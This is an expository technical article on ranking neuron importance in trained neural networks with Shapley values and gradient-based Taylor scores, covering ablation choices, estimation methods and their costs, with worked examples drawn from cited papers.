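# Shapley and Taylor Rankings of Neuron Importance in Trained Networks

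## What it means for a neuron to matter to a network's output

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. It computes the output through layers of small computing elements called neurons, or units. A network may contain thousands or millions of neurons, and a given output depends on some much more than others. Neuron-importance scores measure that dependence. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a neuron's contribution over many versions of the network with some neurons disabled. Taylor scores use derivatives to estimate the effect of removing a neuron. Researchers use the resulting rankings to find the parts of a network that produce a decision, and engineers use them to make networks smaller.

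### Neurons, filters and MLP activations

In the simplest kind of network, a neuron takes the outputs x₁ to xₙ of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ:

activation = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and training sets their values.

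Many image networks use convolutional filters. A filter applies one small set of weights at every position of the image, so its output is a grid of activations. Researchers usually treat the filter as a single unit and remove it at all positions together. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) counts 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer adds to. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP expands the token's list into a longer one, applies a nonlinearity, and projects the result back down. The entries of the longer list just before the projection down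 are the MLP activations, and each position in that list counts as a neuron. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, about 459,000 in all.

The number of elements needed to explain a model's behavior depends heavily on where in the MLP they are measured. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of elements that could reproduce a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets were about 100 times smaller when chosen from the MLP activations than from the MLP's outputs after the projection. They suspect this is because the nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, which gives individual activations a meaning that individual coordinates of the projected output lack.

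### Forward pass, loss and gradient

A forward pass runs an input through the layers in order and produces one number, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the right answer. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, which is 0.69 when that probability is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss.

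Training uses the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss, to decide which way to adjust the network's parameters. Each derivative gives the rate at which the loss would change if one quantity changed very slightly. A backward pass computes all the derivatives together by applying the chain rule from the loss back towards the input. It also gives the derivative with respect to every neuron's activation, so Taylor scores take little compute. However, removing a neuron is rarely a slight change. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) object that gradients are local and can misrepresent a component's overall importance when the network is highly nonlinear.

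### Three choices behind any importance score

Whether a neuron matters depends on what would change without it. Measuring that change requires choosing the quantity to explain, the inputs to average over, and the value to substitute for the missing neuron.

The same neuron can be negligible by one measure of a network's performance and very important by another. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, studied an image network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places. When they removed a filter that responds to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With equally many test images per class, overall accuracy is the mean of the class accuracies, so a 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers it by only 0.06 points.

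Ghorbani and Zou's method can rank neurons by their effect on any number that can be measured on a network, including overall accuracy, recall on one class (the share of that class's images that the network labels correctly) and the disparity in performance between demographic groups. For language models, Arora and colleagues use the difference between two logits, such as those for "is" and "are". It also matters whether the output is compared with the correct answer or with the network's own original answer. A neuron that causes a mistake has a large influence on the original output, but removing it improves accuracy.

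A local score measures a neuron's importance for one input, and a global score averages over a dataset. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They measured the effect of removing all six with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The median divergence across 8,000 prompts ending in "an" was 4.99, a very large change. The predictions hardly changed for some stock phrases, such as "to give you an" (example). The average effect would be far smaller over ordinary text, where few words follow "an". A neuron that helps on half the inputs and hurts equally on the other half gets a global score of zero because its effects cancel. Taking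 absolute values before averaging prevents this, but the score then measures the size of a neuron's effect and not whether it helps.

### Zero and mean ablation

Disabling a neuron is called ablation. Later layers still use the neuron's output, so the experimenter has to replace it with some value. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, while mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a reference set of inputs. Ghorbani and Zou chose the mean because it stops information from flowing through a filter while preserving the average signal to the next layer.

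Li and Janson split the damage from replacing a neuron's value into two parts, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of what the neuron conveyed about this particular input, and it is the part that an importance score should capture. Spoofing is the harm caused by the replacement value itself, either because later layers process the input as if it were a different one or because the value conflicts with the remaining information. Such a conflict can put later layers into states that never arose in training, where nothing ensured that they would behave sensibly.

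Replacing a neuron's activation with zero can produce an abnormal state if the neuron is rarely near zero. Replacing it with the mean can do the same, since a neuron that outputs 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the rest never outputs its mean of 5. Even a value that is normal for one neuron may be abnormal in combination with the values of others. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two neurons whose joint activations always lie within a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one input puts them at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Copying the first neuron's value from the first case into the second gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. Such a departure is harmless if the next layer's weights cancel it out, but it is misleading if it activates pathways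 that are normally inactive, because the experimenter then observes a mechanism that the network does not ordinarily use.

Zero ablation and mean ablation differ most sharply on a handful of very large activations in the residual stream of language models (these are not MLP neurons, but the same choice of replacement arises). *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) reports that setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B reduced average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their means left it at 68.94%. Accuracy depended on these activations being large but not on how they varied from input to input, so zero ablation ranks them as indispensable and mean ablation ranks them as irrelevant.

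Mean ablation can do significantly more damage than zero ablation, as Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, using image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a small benchmark of labelled pictures. But the choice between the two does not always change the conclusion. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares them on sets of neurons in several language models, and the accuracy drops correlate at 0.80 or higher.

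Still, much of what ablation measures may be spoofing. Li and Janson replaced each component's value with the constant that does the least harm. They tested this on a sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small, treating whole attention heads and MLP blocks as components. For the median component, this constant caused 11% of the damage that zero caused and 33% of the damage that the mean caused. They attribute all of the extra damage from zero and the mean to spoofing. The ranking of components also depended on the replacement. Li and Janson made a reference ranking by replacing each component's value with its value on a matched prompt containing different names. The ranking from mean ablation had a correlation of 0.83 with this reference, and the ranking from zero ablation had a correlation of 0.59.

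### The leave-one-out score and redundancy

With the three choices made, the most direct score is the leave-one-out score. Let V(N) be the chosen measure of performance for the whole set of neurons N. The score of neuron i is then

V(N) − V(N without i)

that is, the drop in performance when one neuron is ablated and all the others stay. It takes a separate evaluation for every neuron, so for Llama-3.1-8B about 459,000 runs over the test data.

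Removing one neuron at a time can understate the importance of redundant neurons, whose signal other neurons can supply. Suppose that two neurons carry the same signal and that the network answers correctly as long as at least one of them is active. Removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero, but removing both makes the network answer incorrectly. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, point out that most networks in practical use have far more parameters than they need, so ablating a single neuron often has a negligible effect.

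The six "an" neurons behave much like the pair in this example. Shilov and colleagues disabled nearly all the other MLP neurons in the six layers concerned, then removed the six in every possible combination. The mean divergence from the original prediction was 0.06 with all six present, between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one removed, and 4.56 with all six removed. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which masking some of four critical neurons did mild damage, but masking all four raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to five or six orders of magnitude. The paper calls this a cooperative dependency, but redundancy seems a better word if any one of the four is enough to prevent collapse.

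In another group that Shilov and colleagues examined, however, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A high leave-one-out score is therefore good evidence that the network depends on a neuron, at least under the chosen replacement value, but a low score shows only that the network can do without the neuron while all the others are in place.

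### Why strong activation and large weights are not enough

A strong activation or large weights do not establish that a neuron matters to the output, so measuring them cannot replace ablation. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes its activation ten times larger, but the network still computes exactly the same function. A strong activation may also have little effect because the neuron's outgoing weights are small or because another neuron cancels it.

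Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the zeroing test on a wider range of language models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B.

Other properties of a neuron are also weak evidence that it matters to the output. Amjad and colleagues note that a neuron's output may vary a great deal because it tracks an input feature irrelevant to the task. Morcos and colleagues tested class selectivity, which is how much more a unit responds to one class than to the rest. In their CIFAR-10 networks, more selective units tended to matter less for the overall loss (a correlation of −0.43). Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity poorly predicts the overall damage from removing a unit, but found that it predicts damage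 to individual classes quite well.

Despite the rescaling argument, weight size is a useful hint of a unit's importance, and it takes little compute. In the network of Zhou and colleagues, the sum of a unit's absolute weights correlated with the accuracy lost when the unit was removed, both overall and for the class that lost the most. But Ghorbani and Zou found that Shapley values were more effective at identifying the filters critical to particular classes than weight size, strength of response or the leave-one-out score.

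### Two uses of a ranking

The highest-ranked neurons show where a decision comes from, and the lowest-ranked are those an engineer might delete, a procedure called pruning. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested both groups in a network that classifies scenes. They ranked the 512 filters of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy at recognizing ski resorts, in a test where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top 20 cut that accuracy from 81.4% to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Removing the other 492 instead left ski-resort accuracy at 77.7%.

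This worked very well for locating the filters behind one decision, but it would have been a very poor guide to pruning, because accuracy over all classes was 2.1% without those 492 filters. A pruning score needs to reflect everything the network still has to do.

Pruning may also need a different kind of score from explanation. Engineers often train a network further after pruning it, and *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that this brought performance back to within four percentage points even after about 80% of the filters in the most important layers were removed. The damage that remains after retraining therefore matters more for pruning than the immediate damage, whereas someone explaining a decision cares about the network as it stands. The two uses also differ when two neurons are duplicates, because a search for the neurons behind a decision should return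 both, while an engineer can safely delete one.

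## Shapley values of neurons: definition and estimation

The Shapley value of a neuron is its average effect across many different sets of other active neurons, whereas the leave-one-out score measures its effect only when all the others are active. Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else takes part.

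### The neuron game

Shapley's theory concerns cooperative games, which consist of a set of players and a function that assigns a payoff to every possible group of players, called a coalition. In the neuron game, the players are neurons, and the payoff V(S) of a coalition S is the network's performance, on a chosen measure, after ablating every neuron outside S. The weights stay fixed because, as Ghorbani and Zou note, fine-tuning the network for every coalition would take far too much computation.

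When neuron i joins a coalition S, performance changes by V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S), which is the neuron's marginal contribution to S. The Shapley value φᵢ averages this quantity over all the orders in which the neurons could join, starting from a network with none of them. With n neurons there are n! orders, so

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders π of [V(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − V(Pᵢ(π))]

where Pᵢ(π) is the set of neurons that come before i in the order π. Many orders put the same set S in front of i. If S has s members, they can arrive in s! different orders, and the neurons that come after i can arrive in (n − s − 1)! orders. Grouping these orders together gives the subset formula:

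φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

The weights for each coalition size add up to the same total, because a neuron is equally likely to arrive at any position in a random order. One can therefore compute φᵢ by averaging the marginal contributions within each coalition size, from 0 to n − 1, and then averaging the n results. The leave-one-out score is the result for size n − 1, where all the other neurons are present.

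*Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (Adamczewski, Li and van Gool, 2024) works through an example layer with three nodes. The network's accuracy is 90% with all three nodes and 10% with none. The nodes can be added in six possible orders. Across these orders, adding node 1 raises accuracy by 45, 45, 15, 35, 5 and 5 points, depending on which nodes are already present. The Shapley value of node 1 is the average of these gains, 150/6 = 25 points.

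The paper gives 25 for node 2 and 30.3 for node 3, which, with 25 for node 1, makes a total of 80.3. The total should be 80, because the three nodes' contributions in any one order add up to the full rise from 10% to 90%, and so must their averages. If the values for nodes 1 and 2 are right, node 3's value is exactly 30, and it still ranks first.

### The four axioms

Shapley showed that his formula is the only rule for dividing a payoff that has four properties, known as axioms:

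- Null player: a neuron that changes nothing in any coalition has a value of zero. A neuron whose parameters are all zero is an example.
- Symmetry: two neurons have equal values if they make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- Additivity: if V is the sum of two measures, a neuron's value for V is the sum of its values for the two measures.
- Efficiency: the values of all the neurons sum to V(N) − V(∅), the performance of the whole network minus its performance with every neuron ablated.

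Shapley values are additive, and accuracy on a dataset is an average over inputs, so a neuron's global score (its Shapley value for the dataset) is the average of its local scores (its values for individual inputs). Ghorbani and Zou give the example of hospitals that cannot share patient data. Each hospital could compute the values on its own patients, and the hospitals could then combine the results.

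*Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2020) illustrates the axioms with a small network that outputs the larger of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. The network adds up the contributions of four units. Unit A contributes half of x₂ − x₁ when that is positive, unit B contributes half of x₁ − x₂ when that is positive, and unit C contributes half of x₁ + x₂. Unit D has an outgoing weight of zero, so it contributes nothing. The full network makes no errors, and removing all four units raises its mean squared error to 50. The Shapley values, measured as reductions in this error, are 6.25 for A, 6.25 for B, 37.5 for C and 0 for D. As the axioms require, the null player D gets zero, the symmetric units A and B get equal values, and the four values sum to the total reduction of 50.

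Ghorbani and Zou write the sum of the Shapley values as V(N), which is correct only if a fully ablated network scores zero. This makes almost no difference for Inception-v3, which chooses among a thousand classes, so guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. It makes a large difference for the other network they study, a version of SqueezeNet that identifies gender from photographs of faces with 98% accuracy. About 60% of the test images belong to one class, so a network that always gives the same answer still scores 40% or 60%. The Shapley values therefore sum to about 58 or 38 points, not 98. The ranking is the same either way, but anyone who reads a value as a share of the network's performance needs the right total.

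The proof that no other rule satisfies the axioms also shows how the Shapley value handles interactions. For any group R of neurons, imagine a game that pays 1 if all of R are active and 0 otherwise. Neurons outside R are null players and get nothing. Those inside are symmetric, so by efficiency each gets 1/|R|, where |R| is the size of the group. Every value function with V(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of these simple games, with exactly one possible set of weights c_R. Additivity then leaves only one answer:

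φᵢ = Σ over all groups R containing i of c_R / |R|

For a group R of two or more, c_R is the part of the payoff that smaller groups within it do not account for. *Analysing Neural Network Topologies* (Stier, Gianini and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three players. Alone, A earns 1, B earns 2 and C earns 2. A and B earn 4 together, A and C earn 3, B and C earn 3, and all three earn 5. A and B therefore earn 1 more together than separately, B and C earn 1 less, and there are no other interactions. Splitting each interaction equally gives A 1 + ½ = 1.5, B 2 + ½ − ½ = 2, and C 2 − ½ = 1.5. Duplicate neurons likewise split the credit for their common signal equally.

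The axioms seem to carry over to neural networks, although Stier and colleagues doubt it. Shapley assumed super-additive payoffs, meaning that the payoff of two separate groups together is never less than the sum of their payoffs apart, and accuracy does not behave like this. But efficiency follows from adding up the contributions along each order, and the uniqueness argument above works for any payoffs. Without super-additivity, however, Shapley values can be negative even when no coalition has a negative payoff.

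### Negative values

A negative Shapley value means that adding the neuron lowers performance on average. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) found such neurons in small networks that classify handwritten digits. In networks trained without regularization (a penalty on large weights), some neurons improved performance on certain digits and lowered it on others.

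Ancona and colleagues tested whether negative Shapley values identify harmful units. They removed every unit with a negative value from networks with two hidden layers of 2,048 units and random weights, and never trained the networks. Before the removal, accuracy was about 10% on both MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. Afterward, the best networks reached 50.01% on MNIST and 23.25% on CIFAR-10.

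Ancona and colleagues also found units whose large positive values on some inputs were offset by large negative values on others. They therefore ranked units by the mean plus twice the standard deviation across inputs. This raises the rank of a unit that matters a lot for some inputs, but a unit that does harm on nearly all inputs still ranks low.

The meaning of a Shapley value's sign depends on V. When Ghorbani and Zou searched for filters that make a network vulnerable to manipulated images, they used a V that rose with the attacker's success rate, so they wanted to remove the filters with the highest values.

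### One layer or the whole network

The experimenter also has to choose which neurons are the players. In a single-layer game, only the neurons of one layer can be removed. Ancona and colleagues justify this choice by noting that, when each layer feeds only the next, earlier layers affect the output only through the current layer's activations. The neurons of that layer therefore account for the whole difference between the normal loss and the loss with the layer removed. In a whole-network game, neurons from any layer can be removed together. Ghorbani and Zou prefer this version because a single-layer game leaves out interactions between neurons in different layers.

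Values from separate single-layer games are hard to compare. Suppose that removing any one layer lowers accuracy from 90% to 10%. The values of each layer's units then sum to 80 percentage points, an average of 1.25 per filter in a layer of 64 filters but only 0.16 in a layer of 512. This difference reflects layer width, so merging the two rankings would be misleading.

A game over the whole network scores all neurons on one scale, but most of its coalitions are networks that do not work. When Ghorbani and Zou removed filters in random order, performance collapsed after about 10% were removed from Inception-v3 and about 20% from SqueezeNet. The Shapley value weights every coalition size equally, so about nine-tenths of the weight in Inception-v3 falls on coalitions where adding or removing one filter changes almost nothing. A filter's value is therefore roughly a tenth of its average contribution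 to networks that are at least 90% intact.

### Early uses on neurons

Neuroscientists applied Shapley values to neurons well before they became common in machine learning. In 2004, Keinan and colleagues introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which estimates how much each element of a network contributes from experiments that disable several elements at once. Kötter and colleagues applied the same principle to brain structures in 2007.

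Florin Leon used Shapley values in 2014 to prune very small networks. The pruned networks had at most four hidden neurons and kept accuracies above 90% on problems such as classifying iris flowers. One of Keinan's papers from 2004 already has "artificial and biological networks" in its title, although *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) credits Leon with bringing the Shapley value to neural networks.

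Stier and colleagues separated the design of the game from its use in pruning, and tested it on digit classifiers with 40 hidden neurons. In 2020, both Ancona and colleagues and Ghorbani and Zou applied Shapley values to convolutional networks with thousands of filters. Dixit and colleagues later extended the neuroscience method to outputs with many parts, so that a filter in an image generator gets a separate Shapley value for each pixel. Other recent work adapts the game to particular kinds of network. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) applies the game layer by layer in networks that learn a function for each connection. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) ranks neurons in networks that learn one task after another and have limited capacity for each.

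### The cost of exact values

Adamczewski and colleagues state that exact values for a layer of 64 channels would take 10⁸⁹ operations, which is 64!, the number of possible orders of the channels. The subset formula needs far fewer evaluations because many orders share the same coalitions, and 64 channels form only 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, coalitions. But each coalition requires a run of the network over the test data, so even at a million runs per second the calculation would take more than half a million years. Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit at 15 to 20 units, with 20 units forming about a million coalitions.

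### Permutation sampling and truncation

The simplest estimator replaces the average over all orders with an average over a random sample of them. The experimenter draws a random order, begins with every neuron ablated, switches the neurons on one at a time in that order and records the change in V at each step. One pass takes about n evaluations and gives one sample for every neuron. The estimates are unbiased, and they always sum to V(N) − V(∅) because the contributions in each order do. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sampled orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

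Recommendations for the number of orders vary widely. Stier and colleagues tested artificial games and a standard model of voting in the United Nations Security Council, and concluded that an estimate needs at least 100 orders. They also tried sampling coalitions directly and weighting them as in the subset formula, which needed at least 500 samples. Ancona and colleagues used five orders, and Adamczewski and colleagues used five to ten. So few orders can probably separate strong neurons from weak ones, but cannot be relied on to correctly order neurons that are close in the ranking.

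Small samples reduce computing time. Using 100 images and a single graphics processor, Ancona and colleagues computed values for one layer of their 15-million-parameter version of VGG16, an image network, in 4 to 22 seconds. The method needs no gradients, and for a single-layer game the computation can start from that layer because the earlier activations do not change.

Ghorbani and Zou save time in a whole-network game by truncating each pass. They start with the intact network and remove filters in random order. Once performance drops below a threshold, they stop evaluating the network and record a contribution of zero for every remaining filter. They give the threshold for Inception-v3 as 20% accuracy in one place and 10% in another. Since Inception-v3 fails after losing about a tenth of its filters, truncation avoids about nine-tenths of the evaluations. It also introduces a small bias,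 because no filter is credited with the performance between the threshold and zero.

### The bandit algorithm

Most users want to identify the most important neurons and do not need exact values for the rest. Ghorbani and Zou take advantage of this with an algorithm called Truncated Multi-Armed Bandit Shapley (TMAB-Shapley). A multi-armed bandit problem is like choosing among slot machines with unknown average payouts. A player looking for the best few machines should stop testing a machine once it is clearly good or clearly bad. In TMAB-Shapley, each filter is a machine, and each pull is one sample of the filter's marginal contribution.

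The algorithm keeps a running average for every filter, together with an upper and a lower confidence bound. After t samples, the true value lies within the following distance of the average with probability at least 1 − δ:

√(2 ln(2/δ) × variance / t) + 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1))

The variance is computed from the filter's samples so far, and R is the range of possible contributions, which Ghorbani and Zou set to 1. The user chooses how many top filters to find, and Ghorbani and Zou chose 100. In each round, the algorithm uses the 100th-largest average as a cut-off and samples only the filters whose lower bound is below it and whose upper bound is above it. A filter with both bounds above the cut-off is in the top 100, and one with both below is not. The algorithm stops when no filter's bounds straddle the cut-off, up to a small tolerance.

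Ghorbani and Zou compared TMAB-Shapley with plain permutation sampling on the 2,976 filters of SqueezeNet. Plain sampling took on the order of 100,000 samples per filter. TMAB-Shapley took fewer than 10,000 for most filters, though filters close to the cut-off needed many more, and on average it used 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling. The two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.988, even though the bandit algorithm is not designed to measure every filter accurately. Truncation reduces computation by a further factor of ten.

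The figure of 100,000 is partly due to a cautious stopping rule. With the settings for this test (δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.0001), the second term of the bound alone stays above the tolerance until t reaches about 86,000, however little the samples vary. Ghorbani and Zou call the bounds pessimistic, and the close agreement between the rankings suggests that plain sampling could have stopped much earlier with little harm.

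Even with both shortcuts, estimating the values for all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou report 3,000 passes, most of which ended before 1,500 filters were removed. That makes at most about 4.5 million evaluations on batches of 128 images, although they give the total as 45 million. A leave-one-out ranking would need only 17,216 evaluations.

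### Partial values and weighted regression

Considering only some coalition sizes also reduces computation. Adamczewski and colleagues call the result a partial Shapley value. The smallest version is the leave-one-out score, and larger versions also include the loss from removing every pair of neurons, every triple, and so on. A layer of 64 filters has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, which is manageable, but a layer of 512 has more than 22 million triples.

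Weighted regression uses each evaluation more fully. It treats the Shapley values as the coefficients of a linear model that predicts a coalition's performance from its members:

V(S) − V(∅) ≈ Σ over i in S of φᵢ

The experimenter draws a set of coalitions, writes each as a list of ones and zeros that marks which neurons are present, measures V for each and finds the coefficients with the smallest weighted squared error. A coalition of s neurons out of n has the weight

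(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten neurons, a coalition of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. As *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains, a single player's effect is easiest to see in very small and very large coalitions. Lundberg and Lee, who made this method popular under the name KernelSHAP, showed that with these weights the solution is exactly the Shapley value. That holds when the regression covers all coalitions, and a sample of them gives an approximation.

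Each evaluation of a coalition helps estimate the values of all the neurons in regression, but only one or two in permutation sampling. Adamczewski and colleagues used 1,000 to 5,000 coalitions per layer and found that regression was sometimes numerically unstable. It is also harder to tell when to stop with regression than with permutation sampling.

They also compared the estimators with exact values in two layers of a small digit classifier, one with 10 nodes and one with 20. For each set size from one to five nodes, they searched for the best set to keep and the best set to remove, then measured how much each ranking's choices overlapped with these sets. A score of 1 means the sets were identical. No ranking can match the best set at every size, so the last row gives the highest overlap any ranking could reach.

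| Ranking | Keep, 10 nodes | Remove, 10 nodes | Keep, 20 nodes | Remove, 20 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.702 | 0.916 | 0.332 | 0.330 |
| Partial, up to three nodes | 0.584 | 0.878 | 0.332 | 0.364 |
| Weighted regression | 0.678 | 0.916 | 0.398 | 0.330 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.676 | 0.918 | 0.452 | 0.372 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.688 | 0.944 | not computed | not computed |
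| Best possible ranking | 0.874 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.740 |

Adamczewski and colleagues conclude that the exact Shapley value comes closest to the best ranking. In the smaller layer, this is true for choosing which nodes to remove, but leave-one-out did slightly better at choosing which to keep. In the larger layer, permutation sampling did best on both tasks, though it fell well short of the best ranking. They suggest that leave-one-out gets worse in larger layers because these contain more redundancy. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it comes from two layers of one small network.

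### A learned surrogate

In a large language model, every evaluation takes a lot of compute. In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) train a second, very small network to predict the results of most evaluations. Their players are whole layers, not neurons, so LLaMA-2-7B has only 32 of them.

They first draw 8,000 random coalitions that keep 30, 27, 24, 21 or 18 of the 32 layers, in equal numbers. They run each reduced model on ten short passages from books and score it by dividing the original model's perplexity by the reduced model's, so a score near 1 means little damage. They then train the surrogate, which has 32 inputs and 64 hidden units, to predict the score from the list of layers present. Finally, they draw 80,000 coalitions and use the surrogate to predict the score of each with and without a given layer. The average difference is that layer's estimated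 contribution.

Measuring the 8,000 coalitions takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the surrogate stage takes about another 15. For the same calculation without a surrogate, Ding and colleagues give an estimate of 160 hours in a table but 320 hours in the text. The lower figure fits their measured speed of 8,000 evaluations in 15 minutes, at which evaluating 80,000 coalitions with and without each of 32 layers would take 160 hours.

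The surrogate is reliable only for coalitions like those it was trained on. It explained about 94% of the variance in scores on new coalitions of the same sizes, but only 25% when most of the test coalitions kept just 12 to 16 layers. The estimates are also not strictly Shapley values, because they leave out all coalitions with fewer than 18 layers. Leaving these out may be sensible for pruning, where nobody intends to remove more than about half the model, and Ding and colleagues report good pruning results. Extending the method to single neurons would be difficult. It used 250 measured coalitions per layer, and using 250 per neuron would require about 115 million for the 459,000 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B.

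### Do the axioms track causal relevance?

Shapley's axioms describe a fair way to divide earnings, and it is not obvious that a fair share measures what causes a network's output. The clearest example is the efficiency axiom, which requires the shares to add up to the total earned. That makes sense for business partners, but the effects of removing different neurons need not add up to any particular total.

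An example from Ghorbani and Zou shows how far a neuron's leave-one-out score can differ from its Shapley value. Suppose performance V is 1 when two neurons are both present or both absent, and 0 when only one is present. Removing either neuron from the intact network lowers V from 1 to 0, so each has a leave-one-out score of 1. But whichever neuron is added first lowers V by 1, and whichever is added second raises it by 1, so each has a Shapley value of zero. The example shows, as Ghorbani and Zou intend, that the formula accounts for interactions. It also shows that the formula can rank two indispensable neurons level with a neuron that does nothing.

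Other reasonable axioms lead to other scores. The Banzhaf index, which Diaz-Ortiz, Kempinski and colleagues (2023) discuss in *Using Cooperative Game Theory to Prune Neural Networks*, gives every coalition the same weight, which is equivalent to including each of the other neurons with probability one half. In a large network, nearly all such coalitions contain close to half the neurons. Inception-v3 stops working when it loses a tenth of its filters, so virtually every filter would have a Banzhaf index near zero. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping each neuron with probability d instead. They set d by finding how much random removal makes the network's outputs most variable, so the choice is based on the network's behaviour rather than a fairness axiom.

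The main reply to the objection is that the axioms determine only how to average the marginal contributions. Each contribution is measured by disabling a neuron while keeping everything else the same, which is why Dixit and colleagues describe their scores as causal. A neuron with a nonzero Shapley value must affect performance in at least one coalition. The rankings can also predict the effects of removal. In digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons trained with regularization, Dixit and colleagues found that removing the 40 neurons with the highest values reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 had no effect.

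This answers the claim that Shapley values have nothing to do with causes, but it leaves open which experiments should count. When many neurons are ablated, the spoofing that Li and Janson describe can affect every measurement. Coalitions with few neurons missing are the most informative about what the intact network relies on. Truncation, partial values and the sampling scheme of Ding and colleagues all favour such coalitions, although their main purpose is to save computing time.

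## Taylor scores: estimating removal cost from gradients

A Taylor score estimates how much the loss would rise if a neuron were removed, without removing it. One forward pass and one backward pass over a batch of inputs give the scores for all the neurons. The estimate can be poor because removing a neuron is often a large change.

### First-order and second-order scores

Taylor's theorem approximates a function near a point from its derivatives at that point. Suppose a neuron has activation a on some input, and let L(a) be the loss as a function of that activation, with the input and the weights fixed. If the activation changes by d, the loss changes by

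L(a + d) − L(a) = d × L′ + ½d² × L″ + higher-order terms

where L′ and L″ are the first and second derivatives at the current activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, so d = −a and the removal cost is

L(0) − L(a) ≈ −a × L′ + ½a² × L″

The first-order score keeps only the first term, which is the negative of the activation times the gradient. The second-order score keeps both terms. If a = 2, L′ = −0.3 and L″ = 0.1, the first-order estimate is 0.6 and the second-order estimate is 0.8. A positive cost means the neuron was helping. For mean ablation, d is the neuron's average activation minus its current one. The same formulas give the cost of deleting a single weight, with the weight's value in place of a.

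Unlike activation strength or weight size, a neuron's Taylor score stays the same when its weights are rescaled without changing the network's function, because if the activation becomes ten times larger, the gradient becomes ten times smaller.

The score is often easier to write with a gate, an artificial multiplier z placed after the neuron so that the next layer receives z × a. Setting z to 0 removes the neuron, while z = 1 leaves the network unchanged. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to z at z = 1 is a × L′, so the first-order removal cost is minus this derivative. A convolutional filter needs only one gate for its whole grid of activations, and that gate's derivative is the sum of activation times gradient over all positions.

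### Mozer and Smolensky's gates

Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization* (1988), proposed using such gates to decide which units to trim from a network. They defined a unit's relevance as its leave-one-out score, measured in training error, and estimated it from the gate's derivative.

They tried the method on a task with four inputs, where the network needed only the first to answer perfectly. The first input's estimated relevance was 0.46, and no other estimate exceeded 0.03 in magnitude. The derivative-based estimate was therefore largest for the right input, but it was less than a tenth of the measured removal cost of 5.36.

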